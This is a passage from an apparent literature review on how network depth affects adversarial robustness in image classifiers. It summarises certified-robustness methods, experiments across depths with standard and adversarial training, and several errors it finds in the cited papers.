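A study could find B safer, A safer, or the two equal, depending on the budget. The average r doesn't reveal the difference either, because it is nearly the same for both, at 0.11 for A and 0.10 for B. The full distribution shows that many of A's inputs are very easy to attack and many are hard.

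Real networks can cross in this way too, and weak attacks are not always the reason. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) certified two CIFAR-10 networks of the same depth, one twice as wide as the other. They measured perturbations in the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The wider network's certified accuracy was 2.0 points higher at ε = 36/255, 0.4 points lower at 72/255 and 2.6 points lower at 108/255.

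One can estimate r with an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that succeeds, or by running PGD at many budgets and recording the lowest at which it succeeds on each input. Both methods give an upper limit on r, so masking can still inflate the estimate. Inputs on which the attack never succeeds have to stay in the results, marked as having r above the largest budget tested. Dropping them would exclude the inputs that appear most robust, possibly more of them at one depth than at another.

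### Interval proofs and depth

Certified robustness replaces the attack with a proof, so gradient masking cannot affect it. It can instead underestimate robustness, because the proof may fail on an input where the network is robust. Certified accuracy, the share of inputs on which the network is both correct and provably robust, is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy. If it falls with depth, the deeper networks may be more vulnerable, or the proofs may just be less precise.

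Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest method. It starts with a box that contains every allowed input and calculates a new box after each layer. For a linear layer with weights W and bias b, a box with centre c and radius δ becomes one with

centre Wc + b and radius |W|δ

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. For ReLU, IBP applies the function to the lower and upper ends of each interval. If the final box shows that the correct class always has the highest score, the network is robust on that input.

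The boxes are usually too large because IBP treats units as if they varied independently. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and two hidden units compute h₁ = x and h₂ = 0.5x. If the correct class leads by 1 + h₁ − h₂, its true lead is 1 + 0.5x, which never falls below 0.5. IBP uses only the separate ranges of h₁ (−1 to 1) and h₂ (−0.5 to 0.5), so its lower bound on the lead is −0.5 and it cannot certify the input.

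Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, measure this by tightness, the width of the smallest correct output box divided by the width of the IBP box. In the example it is one third. For linear networks with random starting weights, they prove that tightness falls with the square root of the network's width and exponentially with its depth. It is about 0.056 with two layers and 500 hidden units, and at most 0.056³, or about 0.00018, with six layers of that width. The six-layer network's IBP box is therefore more than 5,000 times as wide as the smallest correct box. This excess width does not show how many adversarial examples a deep network has.

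Training can make the bounds tighter. IBP training calculates the loss from the worst case in the final box. On a small CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, it gave a tightness of 0.803, compared with 0.001 after adversarial training with PGD. It also lowered clean accuracy from 81.2% to 63.0%.

Mao and colleagues used IBP to train convolutional networks with 3 to 13 layers. The share of training images they could certify peaked at 7 layers and then fell. Tightness fell up to 7 layers and rose again beyond that, which they interpret as a sign that IBP training restricts the deeper networks more. Making the 7-layer network wider, up to 16 times the standard width, kept raising the certified share, though by less and less. On test images, doubling the width usually helped a little, for example from 62.84% to 63.28% with one training method. (They report an improvement in every setting, but their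 figures include one small decline, from 34.17% to 33.98%.)

The peak at 7 layers is good evidence about which networks suit IBP training but weak evidence about vulnerability, because the same imprecise method both trained and certified the networks. A more exact verifier can certify networks whose IBP bounds are much looser. On the small CIFAR-10 network, SABR, which trains on smaller boxes, produced a tightness of only 0.182, but the verifier certified 57.7% of the test images, compared with 51.3% after IBP training. Running such a verifier and a strong attack at every depth would give a lower and an upper bound on robust accuracy, respectively. If only the lower bound fell with depth, imprecise proofs would be the likelier explanation. If the deep network's upper bound fell below the shallow network's lower bound, the deep network would certainly be more vulnerable.

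### Networks with a limited Lipschitz constant

Another kind of proof uses the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in a network's output to change in its input. If the correct class leads by 3 and the lead has a Lipschitz constant of at most 10, no perturbation smaller than 0.3 can change the label. To bound the constant of a whole network, researchers usually multiply the bounds for its layers, so looseness in the layer bounds compounds with depth.

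In *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) found that the usual bound is loose for ordinary residual blocks. For a block x + g(x), where g has Lipschitz constant K, that bound is 1 + K. It is exact only if x and g(x) can point in the same direction, which is unlikely in high-dimensional space. If K is 1 and the two are always at right angles, the bound is 2 but the block's true constant is √2. Over 18 such blocks, the bound is 2¹⁸ = 262,144, while the true constant is at most 512.

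Their solution, LiResNet, makes the branch a single convolution without a nonlinearity, and applies the nonlinearity after the addition. The block is then equivalent to one ordinary convolution, whose constant is easy to estimate accurately. They trained three designs with 256 channels for certification on CIFAR-10, at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255:

| Blocks | Plain convolutional, certified | Ordinary residual, certified | LiResNet, certified |
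|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64.0% | 60.3% | 65.5% |
| 12 | 59.2% | 60.0% | 66.3% |
| 18 | did not converge | 60.1% | 66.6% |

Depth lowers certified accuracy in the plain networks, barely changes it in the ordinary residual ones and raises it slightly in LiResNet. With 36 blocks, LiResNet reaches 66.9% certified accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, it peaks at 30.7% with 24 blocks and gets 30.4% with 36. These figures are averages over five runs. The width is constant, so the deeper networks also have more parameters.

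The decline of the plain networks looks like a training problem. A LiResNet block is equivalent to one convolution, so a plain network with the same number of blocks can represent the same functions, yet at 12 blocks it is 7.1 points behind. Its clean accuracy also fell, from 77.9% with 6 blocks to 72.5% with 12. The share of its correct answers that Hu and colleagues could certify as stable barely changed, from 82.2% to 81.7%. This share is between 81% and 83% for all three designs at every depth in the table. Depth therefore affected these networks' accuracy but had little effect on the share of correct answers that could be certified.

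The LipNeXt networks of 2026 avoid loose layer bounds by construction. Their learned matrices are orthogonal, which means that they preserve distances, and none of their other operations can increase them. The Lipschitz constant is therefore at most 1 at any depth. Hu and colleagues tested these networks on 400 ImageNet classes at an ℓ2 budget of 1. They varied depth at constant width and also at a constant size of about a billion parameters:

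| Depth | Certified at width 2,048 | Width at a billion parameters | Certified at a billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 22.4% | 8,192 | 28.6% |
| 16 | 24.7% | 5,792 | 29.2% |
| 32 | 26.2% | 4,096 | 30.0% |
| 64 | 26.9% | 2,896 | 29.6% |
| 128 | 26.8% | 2,048 | 28.9% |

The shallowest network has the lowest certified accuracy in both comparisons. At constant width, the benefit of depth levels off at about 64. At constant size, the best depth is 32, though the results span only 1.4 points. That peak is uncertain because the bottom row appears to list the same network twice, with a depth of 128 and a width of 2,048, but with certified accuracies of 26.8% and 28.9%. The paper does not explain this 2.1-point difference, which is larger than the whole range at constant size.

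## What do experiments with standard training find?

Networks trained only on unaltered data are hard to compare because a strong attack at the usual budget defeats nearly all of them. *NERO-Net* (Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço, 2026) used an evolutionary search to design CIFAR-10 classifiers meant to resist attacks without adversarial training. After standard training, the best design kept 47.9% of its correct answers under FGSM at ε = 8/255, compared with 39.7% for NSGA-Net, the older design the search started from. Under 20-step PGD, the new design kept 0.13% and NSGA-Net kept none.

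A study that attacked networks of different depths with PGD at this budget would therefore find them all equally vulnerable. Researchers avoid this by using one-step attacks or very small budgets, by measuring the smallest perturbation that fools each network, or by altering images without optimising the changes against the network being tested.

One-step attacks are a poor basis for choosing a design. The ranking reversed after adversarial training, when NSGA-Net kept 47.1% of its correct answers under AutoAttack and the new design kept 40.4%. The comparison is also weak evidence about depth, because the new design has 26.7 million parameters to NSGA-Net's 3.4 million. In early trials, the search sometimes chose networks that gave almost every image the same label. Such networks seem robust when robustness is measured only on images classified correctly before the attack, so Valentim and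 colleagues added a rule that rejects any network giving one label to more than 90% of images.

### From one layer to three

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) ran the earliest of these depth experiments in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*. They trained very small convolutional networks with one, two and three hidden layers on CIFAR-10. Each hidden layer had 50 filters and ended with a pooling step that halved the image resolution. They stopped training early where necessary so that all three networks misclassified about 35% of images. They measured robustness as the ℓ2 length of the smallest perturbation their attack found that changed the label, divided by the length of the image. By this measure, robustness rose clearly from one layer to two and only marginally from two to three.

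Size probably doesn't explain the first gain. The paper gives no parameter counts, but they come to about 132,000, 98,000 and 137,000 if the filters preserve the resolution and the last hidden layer feeds the ten outputs directly. Under these assumptions, the two-layer network is the smallest, because its second pooling step leaves the output layer with far fewer inputs. In a separate test, changing the number of filters in the one-layer network barely affected robustness.

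The extra pooling might explain the gain instead, since it came with every added layer. Early stopping may also explain some of it, since the deeper networks probably reached 35% error sooner, and the shorter training may have made them more robust.

Fawzi and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to classifiers that are too inflexible for their task, and they tested this on support vector machines, an older type of classifier. With every image scaled to length 1, the smallest perturbation that changed the classifier's answer when telling handwritten 4s from 5s averaged 0.08 for a linear classifier, 0.24 for a cubic one and 0.32 for the most flexible one. Flexibility helped much less on the harder task of telling aeroplanes from cars, where the same three classifiers averaged 0.04, 0.04 and 0.06.

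Fawzi and colleagues also compared two published ImageNet networks, VGG-16 and VGG-19. Both changed their classification after a perturbation of about 0.3% of the image's Euclidean length. They conclude that extra layers help a shallow network but make little difference to one that is already deep.

*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) reports a benefit from network capacity in general. With standard training, more complex networks had lower combined error on clean and attacked inputs. Because this measure includes clean error, some of the improvement may just be better classification of clean inputs.

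### Published ImageNet models

The 18 ImageNet classifiers of Su and colleagues show how the same data can seem to support opposite conclusions. AlexNet, with 8 layers, was the most robust of them, and NASNet, the most accurate, was among the least robust. For the six models with the best combinations of accuracy and robustness, Su and colleagues fitted the size of the smallest successful ℓ∞ perturbation to clean accuracy:

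perturbation = 0.029 · ln(1 − accuracy) + 0.062

Halving the error therefore reduces the perturbation by about 0.02 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or roughly 60% of AlexNet's value. The six models include AlexNet, the 16- and 19-layer VGG networks and a 152-layer residual network. The deeper models are mostly more accurate, so plotting their robustness against depth would make depth look harmful.

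The trend reverses within families. Fooling deeper residual networks, Inception networks and DenseNets (in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block) took slightly larger ℓ∞ perturbations than fooling shallower members of the same family. The residual networks also became more accurate, from 75.6% with 50 layers to 77.8% with 152. According to the formula, that increase in accuracy should have made the perturbation about 0.003 smaller, so something that came with the extra layers more than offset this effect.

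Network size is one possible confounder, since the 152-layer residual network has 60.6 million parameters and the 50-layer one has 25.7 million. The Inception networks also changed in design from one version to the next.

A reanalysis of these data would also need to correct the depths of the three MobileNets, small networks made for phones. The paper lists them as having 128, 160 and 224 layers, but those numbers are the widths of their input images in pixels. All three have 28 layers. The error makes MobileNet-0.50-160, one of the most vulnerable models, look like one of the deepest.

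*Depth, Breadth, and Complexity* (Juraev, Abdukhamidov and colleagues, 2022) also compared published ImageNet models from the residual, VGG and DenseNet families. PGD failed more often as the number of layers increased, and the 152-layer residual network and the 201-layer DenseNet were among the hardest to fool. The paper reports no perturbation budget. PGD usually succeeds on almost every image against networks with only standard training, so the failures could come from a small budget or from an attack that stalled.

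Their second attack, HopSkipJump, makes stalled gradients a less likely explanation because it uses only the labels that the network returns, not gradients. It also had to alter images more to fool deeper networks, although Juraev and colleagues tried it on only 200 images. In a separate comparison of seven designs, they found that parameter count did not play an important role. This does not rule out an effect of size within a family, where the deeper models are also larger.

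Replacing a deep model with a shallower one from the same family may give little protection. Su and colleagues used a many-step version of FGSM to make adversarial examples for one residual network, DenseNet or VGG network, and found that these almost always fooled networks of other depths in the same family. However, their perturbations were very visible (ε = 0.3).

### Plain and residual networks

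*Architectural Adversarial Robustness* compares matched plain and residual networks of various depths on CIFAR-10. Its "depth n" networks have 6n convolutional layers. At constant width, the residual networks became more robust to FGSM as depth increased, while the deepest plain networks were hard to train. Plain networks beat their residual counterparts only at 18 and 24 convolutional layers, and only in the wider of the two sets of networks (width 8, not width 4).

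The paper explains these exceptions by saying that the residual networks stopped learning too early to gain robustness late in training, but another of its results casts doubt on this. In a training curve for the smallest depth, the ordinary network became less robust as training continued. Only networks that refine their internal values over several passes gained robustness late. The exceptions may therefore have another cause, and repeating the runs with different seeds would show whether they persist.

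The strongest evidence against depth on images comes from Kent (2022), in *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness*. Kent compares a network to a chaotic system, in which a small difference in the starting point grows at every step. If each layer enlarges the difference by a constant factor, the total grows exponentially with depth:

|change after layer l| ≈ |δ| · e^(λl)

Here δ is the perturbation of the input and λ the growth rate per layer. To measure the total effect, Kent divides the change in the network's output by the size of the perturbation and calls the result the susceptibility ratio. He trained plain convolutional networks on Food-101, a set of food photographs in 101 classes. All had batch normalisation and the same training recipe. Their average ratios were:

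| Convolutional layers | 32 channels | 64 channels | 128 channels | 256 channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 579 | 610 | 587 | 577 |
| 4 | 1,470 | 1,658 | 1,632 | 1,696 |
| 8 | 2,144 | 2,224 | 2,537 | 2,371 |
| 16 | 2,361 | 2,401 | 2,485 | 2,846 |
| 32 | 3,163 | 3,019 | 2,988 | 3,257 |
| 64 | 2,046 | 2,214 | 3,103 | 2,472 |

The ratio rose about fivefold from 2 layers to 32, then fell at 64 layers for three of the four widths, which is far from exponential growth. Networks with random weights came closer to exponential growth, and at 32 channels their ratio rose from 0.7 to 109. But their ratios were also lower at 64 layers than at 32, so poor training of the deepest networks cannot fully explain the drop.

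In Kent's networks, depth seems to affect the ratio more than size does. Kent varied both depth and width, so the table allows a rough comparison at equal size. The network with 2 layers of 256 channels and the one with 64 layers of 32 channels have parameter counts within about 20% of each other if the filters are 3×3. Their ratios are 577 and 2,046. The networks with 8 layers of 128 channels and 32 layers of 64 channels are also nearly equal in size, and their ratios are 2,537 and 3,019. Going from 32 channels to 256 multiplies the parameters by up to 64, but the ratio rises with every increase in width only at 16 layers.

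A higher ratio doesn't by itself make a network easier to fool. Multiplying all the output scores by ten multiplies the ratio by ten but leaves every label unchanged. Suppose a shallow network has a ratio of 600 and its output must change by 0.6 to alter the label, while a deep network has a ratio of 3,000 and its output must change by 3. Both then fail at a perturbation of about 0.001.

Kent therefore also measured accuracy under attack, which fell as the ratio rose. The correlation between the two was −0.911 with a perturbation of 0.01 (the root mean square change per pixel value). Differences in clean accuracy cannot explain this, because Kent attacked only images that every trained network had classified correctly. So the plain networks became easier to fool as they went from 2 layers to 32.

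The attack may have exaggerated the difference. It took only five steps with a fixed learning rate, and in ordinary gradient ascent the length of a step is proportional to the size of the gradient. Steeper gradients in the deep networks could therefore have let the attack make more progress. A longer attack would show whether the shallow networks keep their advantage.

The shallow networks also have much smaller receptive fields, because Kent's networks reduce the resolution only at the start. The two-layer network probably recognises food mostly by colour and texture, so the networks may differ in which image features they use as well as in depth.

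Kent's residual networks show almost none of this effect:

| Layers | 18 | 34 | 50 | 101 | 152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptibility ratio | 781 | 791 | 854 | 893 | 847 |

The 152-layer network's ratio is only 8% higher than the 18-layer network's. All five residual networks also had similar accuracy under attack, about the same as that of the plain network with 2 layers and 32 channels. Kent's general conclusion that susceptibility "grows significantly with the depth of the model" therefore applies to his plain networks but hardly to his residual ones.

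Even the small rise in the residual networks may not come from depth. The largest increase is between 34 and 50 layers, where the standard design switches from two-layer blocks to three-layer blocks with four times as many output channels. That switch affects most comparisons between shallow and deep residual networks.

### Noise, changes of appearance and other attacks

Cheng and Hu (2020), in *Architectural Resilience to Foreground-and-Background Adversarial Noise*, tested residual networks with 18, 34, 50 and 101 layers on MNIST. They trained each network to 99% accuracy on validation images, then changed up to 200 randomly chosen pixels per image. Deeper networks generally did better. For three of the four kinds of noise, most of the improvement came between 34 and 50 layers, where the block design also changes. For noise at the edges of digits, accuracy improved at every step in depth.

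Their comparison across designs does not fit a general benefit from depth. With 100 changes per image, accuracy was:

| Network | White to black | Black to white | Random pixels | Edge pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 68.3% | 68.6% | 64.2% | 78.2% |
| VGG-19 | 89.4% | 83.1% | 75.5% | 78.7% |
| Residual, 50 layers | 69.0% | 70.9% | 64.2% | 56.9% |

The network with one hidden layer roughly matches the 50-layer residual network on three kinds of noise and beats it by 21 points on the fourth, despite lower clean accuracy. VGG-19 is the best of the three throughout. Cheng and Hu suspect that skip connections are a weakness, although these networks differ in many other ways.

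Random noise is also a poor substitute for an attack, because a network can be robust to random changes and still have an adversarial example very close to each input. In the digit experiment by Fawzi and colleagues, random noise of length 0.97 had at most a 1% chance of changing the linear classifier's answer, while an adversarial perturbation needed an average length of only 0.08 to change it.

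In *Investigating the Effect of Classifier Depth on Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Schoeberle (2020) tested gender classifiers trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, using attacks that alter meaningful features of a picture instead of adding faint noise. Plain convolutional networks were less susceptible when they had more layers, while residual networks were about equally vulnerable at every depth and more susceptible overall. Schoeberle suggests that skip connections may carry gradients back to the input more effectively. If so, the plain networks may have done better partly because the attack was less effective without those connections, and adding layers to a plain network may also have helped partly by weakening the attack.

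*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger comparison, based on model size. It covers 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a drop of 13.4 percentage points in average attack success rate. Larger models had usually trained on more data, but the drop was still 12.5 points after adjusting for this. The apparent benefit of ten times as much data shrank from 3.2 points to 0.5 after adjusting for model size.

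The study does not separate depth from width, and larger models usually have more of both. For example, the "large" version of the standard vision transformer has 24 blocks, twice as many as the "base" version, and each block is a third wider. The attacks include colour shifts, geometric masks laid over the image, blur and artistic renditions. Unlike FGSM and PGD, they do not use gradients or limit the size of the change. Zimmerli and colleagues call for tests with gradient-based attacks to see whether the trend holds.

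### Robustness measured in attack time

Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Approach to Robustness Modelling for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked whether extra layers are worth their cost. They trained five residual networks of different depths on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and ran several attacks on them. They then borrowed a method that engineers use to predict how long a machine part will last from tests under extreme conditions. Let S(t) be the probability that an input is still correctly classified after t seconds of attack. Their model is

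S(t) = S₀(φt), with φ = exp(θ₁x₁ + … + θₚxₚ)

where S₀ is a baseline curve and the x values describe the network and the attack, including depth and the size of the perturbation. Each factor speeds up or slows down failure by a constant multiple. They compare the expected time to failure, E[T], with the training time per sample:

C = training time / E[T]

If training takes 50 milliseconds per sample and an attack takes 5 on average, C is 10. Meyers and colleagues consider a model broken when C is far above 1, because attacking it then takes much less time than training it. They conclude that adding layers increases training time and provides little or no protection against attacks.

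This finding concerns computing time and does not translate directly into attack success rate. Each attack step takes longer on a deeper network, so an attack can take more seconds to succeed even if the same perturbation would fool both networks. If doubling the depth doubles both the training time and the attack time, C stays the same. Reporting the number of attack steps, or the smallest successful perturbation, would separate robustness from computing speed.

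The paper's formula for E[T] is also wrong. It integrates t·S(t) over time, which gives half the average of T², whereas the average of T is the integral of S(t) alone. The values of C would be wrong if the calculations followed the printed formula.

### Where the results disagree

The table leaves out *NERO-Net* and the comparison of 36 vision models, since neither isolates depth even roughly.

| Study | Networks and data | Depths | Attack or alteration | Main controls | Effect of more layers on robustness |
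|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fawzi and colleagues | Plain, CIFAR-10 | 1 to 3 hidden layers | Smallest ℓ2 perturbation | Width, clean error | Clear gain, then little |
| Su and colleagues | Published families, ImageNet | 22 to 169 layers | Smallest ℓ∞ perturbation | Family | Slight gain in three families |
| Juraev and colleagues | Published families, ImageNet | Up to 201 layers | PGD, HopSkipJump | Family | Gain |
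| *Architectural Adversarial Robustness* | Residual, CIFAR-10 | 6 or more convolutional layers | FGSM | Width | Gain |
| Kent | Plain, Food-101 | 2 to 64 convolutional layers | Five-step gradient attack | Width, training recipe | Loss up to 32 layers |
| Kent | Residual, Food-101 | 18 to 152 layers | Five-step gradient attack | Training recipe | Almost none |
| Cheng and Hu | Residual, MNIST | 18 to 101 layers | Random pixel changes | Clean accuracy | Gain |
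| Schoeberle | Plain, CelebA | Several | Semantic | Type of network | Gain |
| Schoeberle | Residual, CelebA | Several | Semantic | Type of network | None |
| Meyers and colleagues | Residual, three datasets | Five depths | Several | Type of network | Little or none |

Skip connections seem to prevent large losses from depth, which accounts for part of the pattern. In experiments on residual networks, the effect of depth ranged from none to a gain in robustness. Results vary much more for plain networks, which lack skip connections, and depth can help or hurt. Kent's plain networks became easier to fool with depth, as did elShehaby and Matrawy's plain intrusion detectors. But Fawzi and colleagues and Schoeberle found that extra layers made plain networks more robust, as did Stokes and colleagues in malware detection.

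The type of attack doesn't explain the disagreement either. Under FGSM, depth helped residual image networks but hurt traffic detectors. On the published ImageNet models, PGD and HopSkipJump gave consistent results, although only PGD uses gradients. The perturbation budget may matter more, but few of these studies report results over a wide range of budgets. Fawzi and colleagues and Su and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the smallest successful perturbation, and neither found that depth reduced robustness within a network family.

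Some of Kent's fivefold rise in the susceptibility ratio could be due to the choice of metric, since the ratio depends on the scale of the output, but this cannot explain the accompanying fall in accuracy under attack.

The effect of adding layers may depend on how many the network already has. Fawzi and colleagues found their largest gain between one layer and two, and the residual networks in *Architectural Adversarial Robustness* started with only six convolutional layers. Kent's residual networks started with 18 and changed little as they got deeper. A few more layers may make a very shallow network more robust by letting it represent the task properly, after which further layers add little. The main exception is Kent's plain networks, whose ratio nearly tripled between two layers and four.

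That result conflicts most directly with the one from Fawzi and colleagues, because both experiments used small plain networks at constant width. Any of three differences could explain the conflict. Fawzi and colleagues matched the networks' clean error by stopping some of them early, while Kent trained all of his for 50 epochs. Their networks pool after every layer, while Kent's reduce the resolution only at the start. Kent also used batch normalisation, which reduced robustness in the CIFAR-10 networks of Galloway and colleagues. Testing every combination of these differences in Kent's two- and four-layer networks would take eight versions of each depth, and the networks are small enough to train each version with several seeds.

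## What happens under adversarial training?

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report that a WRN-28-10 with standard training classified 94.8% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly and none under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, a network of the same design had 50.8% robust accuracy at the same ε after adversarial training. When a network still classifies about half the images correctly under attack, differences of a point or two between depths become visible.

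Adversarial training also makes the task harder, because the network has to label every input in the ε-ball correctly, not only the training example at its center. Early work concluded that this requires more capacity, meaning the network must be able to represent a larger range of functions. Mądry and colleagues found that wider networks became substantially more robust. Later researchers tested whether adding layers has the same effect.

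### Up to 638 layers on ImageNet

*Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (Xie and Yuille, 2019) trained residual networks with 152 to 638 layers on ImageNet, using only attacked images. Adding residual blocks made the networks deeper but also increased the parameter count. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 16 of its 255 levels, four times the usual ImageNet budget. But the attacker had to make the network assign each image to one randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any error. The test used 2,000 PGD steps. The last column of the table divides accuracy under attack by clean accuracy.

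| Layers | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 | 62.1% | 42.2% | 68.0% |
| 200 | 63.5% | 43.8% | 69.0% |
| 338 | 65.4% | 44.6% | 68.2% |
| 518 | 66.7% | 46.2% | 69.3% |
| 638 | 67.2% | 46.7% | 69.5% |

Accuracy under attack rises with each increase in depth, by about 2.2 points per doubling. Going from 152 layers to 338 raised accuracy under attack by 2.4 points with adversarial training, but raised clean accuracy by only 0.5 points with standard training. Xie and Yuille conclude that networks usually considered deep are still shallow for adversarial training.

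Most of the gain comes from higher clean accuracy, though. If the share of correct answers that survive the attack had stayed at 68.0%, the 638-layer network would still have reached 45.7% under attack, which accounts for 3.5 of the 4.5 points. This calculation uses the clean accuracy of 67.2% in the paper's table, but the paper's text gives 68.7%. With the higher figure, the surviving share would be 68.0%, the same as for 152 layers, and clean accuracy would explain the whole gain. Depth made these networks more accurate with and without an attack, but hardly changed the attack success rate (ASR).

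The 638-layer network led the 152-layer one by 4.8 points under 10 PGD steps and by 4.5 points under 2,000, so a weak attack doesn't explain its lead. The longer attack lowered both networks' scores by about ten points.

Training details had effects of similar size. Training the 152-layer network against 5 PGD steps instead of 30 lowered its score by 4.4 points, almost exactly the gain from adding 486 layers. Using fixed averages in batch normalisation for the last ten epochs, as all the networks in the table did, added 3.0 points. Halving the batch size to 2,048 added 1.1 points, which brought the 152-layer network within half a point of the 200-layer one.

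### A grid of depths and widths

The ImageNet experiment can't separate depth from size because width stayed constant. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* varied both on CIFAR-10, with four depths and three widths. The attack combined AutoAttack with a second one that aims at each wrong class in turn. Half of the results come from training with 500,000 extra images:

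| Layers | Width 10 | Width 15 | Width 20 | Width 10, extra images | Width 15, extra images | Width 20, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 50.80% | 51.79% | 51.78% | 58.41% | 59.81% | 59.90% |
| 34 | 51.18% | 51.12% | 52.91% | 58.52% | 59.61% | 60.90% |
| 40 | 51.89% | 52.18% | 53.19% | 59.47% | 60.44% | 60.97% |
| 46 | 52.02% | 52.74% | 53.24% | 59.40% | 60.56% | 61.14% |

Going from 28 layers to 46 helped in all six columns, by 0.75 to 1.46 points. Doubling the width helped in all eight comparisons, by 0.98 to 2.38 points. Individual steps in depth help less reliably, and at width 15 the 34-layer network is slightly worse than the 28-layer one in both settings. The paper gives an error range, about a quarter of a point, only for the smallest network.

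The grid includes WRN-46-15 and WRN-28-20, the matched pair from the discussion of network size. Without the extra images, the deeper network's clean accuracy was slightly lower (86.73% against 86.87%), so in this case its lead comes from resisting the attack.

The rest of the grid suggests a smaller advantage for depth at equal size. Without extra images, going from 28 layers to 46 adds 1.21 points on average. Reducing the width from 20 to 15 subtracts about 0.54, if robustness rises linearly with the logarithm of width. That leaves a lead of about 0.7 points, and the same calculation with extra images gives 0.3. Another pair of similarly sized networks also suggests a smaller advantage. WRN-46-10 (about 66 million parameters) beats WRN-28-15 (about 82 million) by 0.23 points without extra images but trails it by 0.41 with them.

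This is the cleanest evidence on depth under adversarial training for networks of equal size. It favours the deeper network, but only by a fraction of a point, and the range of depths is narrow, since the deepest network has fewer than twice as many layers as the shallowest.

### Where the blocks are

In that grid, all three stages of a network have the same number of blocks. Huang, Wang and colleagues varied the stages independently. They started from the standard WRN-34-10, which has five blocks per stage (written 5-5-5), and gave each stage 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks, producing 125 networks with 10 to 58 layers. They trained each network adversarially on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD and tested it with twenty-step PGD, both at ε = 8/255.

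Having more parameters did not reliably make a network more robust. Some networks with over 80 million parameters were less robust than some with 20 million. The most robust network, 9-7-1, had 22.19 million parameters, less than half of the 46.2 million in the standard network, which ranked 45th.

It would be easy to take 9-7-1 for a shallower network, but it has 17 blocks to the standard network's 15, and 38 layers to its 34. It is smaller because blocks differ so much in size. A block consists of two convolutions with 3×3 filters. If it has c channels throughout, each convolution has 9c² weights, so the block has 18c²:

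| Stage | Channels | Weights per block | FLOPs per block |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 160 | 0.46 million | 0.47 billion |
| Second | 320 | 1.84 million | 0.47 billion |
| Last | 640 | 7.37 million | 0.47 billion |

The first block in a stage has somewhat fewer weights than the others, because it receives fewer channels than it outputs. Going from 5-5-5 to 9-7-1 removes four blocks from the last stage, or 29.5 million weights. It adds four blocks to the first stage and two to the second, or 5.5 million weights, for a net loss of 24 million. Computation rises by about 14%, from 6.66 to 7.6 billion FLOPs, because every block uses the same number of FLOPs and there are two more blocks.

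The same arithmetic explains why the largest networks did poorly. A network with seven blocks in the last stage has only about 70 million parameters, even with nine blocks in each of the first two stages. Every network above 80 million parameters therefore has nine blocks in the last stage, where extra blocks do harm. Their poor results do not show that nine blocks in the earlier stages would be too many.

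The networks with about 20 million parameters, whose robust accuracy varied by about six points, differ in both depth and block placement. For example, 9-7-1 has 38 layers and 1-1-3 has 14, but they have the same number of convolution weights, because eight first-stage blocks and six second-stage blocks together have as many weights as two last-stage blocks. 9-7-1 and 1-7-9 have the same depth and FLOPs, but 1-7-9 has about 77 million parameters. Comparing the first pair over several seeds would show the combined effect of depth and placement at one size, and comparing the second pair would show the combined effect of placement and size at one depth.

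### Removing blocks from one stage

Huang, Wang and colleagues also changed one stage at a time, keeping five blocks in each of the other two. The only change that improved robustness was removing blocks from the last stage. The 5-5-1 network, with 26 layers, was more robust than the standard 34-layer network.

That supports removing layers, but the benefit depends on which ones are removed. The five best networks in the grid all have one or three blocks in the last stage, and the best four have seven or nine in the second. The top two have nine in the first. Cutting the last stage from five blocks to one would make a network shallower and more robust. Adding blocks to the earlier stages would then make it deeper again, and more robust still.

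The last stage can't go entirely. Without it, robust accuracy fell two points below that of the standard network.

The benefit doesn't require removing any layers. A network that kept all 34 layers but narrowed the last stage from 640 channels to 256 had 17.05 million parameters and was about as robust as 9-7-1. Narrowing the earlier stages mostly reduced robustness, as removing blocks from them did. The common factor is the capacity of the last stage, which can be reduced through depth or width. None of the 25 networks that combined the five best depth settings with the five best width settings beat the network with only a narrower last stage.

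Narrowing the last stage also helped in other designs, though by less. When Huang, Wang and colleagues did this to the 11-layer VGG network, its parameters fell from 9.2 to 5.8 million and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 39.84% to 40.65% at the best checkpoint. A 121-layer DenseNet gained only 0.2 points. On ImageNet, they narrowed the last stage of a 50-layer residual network and widened the whole network to restore its size, and its accuracy under ten-step PGD rose by 0.7 points. Depth stayed constant in all three cases.

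The researchers attribute the pattern to a trade-off between capacity and the Lipschitz constant, which is part of the theory of depth. In direct measurements, shrinking the last stage made predictions more stable under attack. Shrinking the early stages reduced both stability and clean accuracy.

### Why 343 networks show no correlation

Huang, Lu and colleagues found no substantial correlation between depth and robustness in 343 networks with 16 to 70 layers and 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 9 or 11 blocks per stage. They trained the networks with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that adds a penalty when an attack changes the network's output. In a similar experiment with 512 width settings, they found no correlation between width and robustness either.

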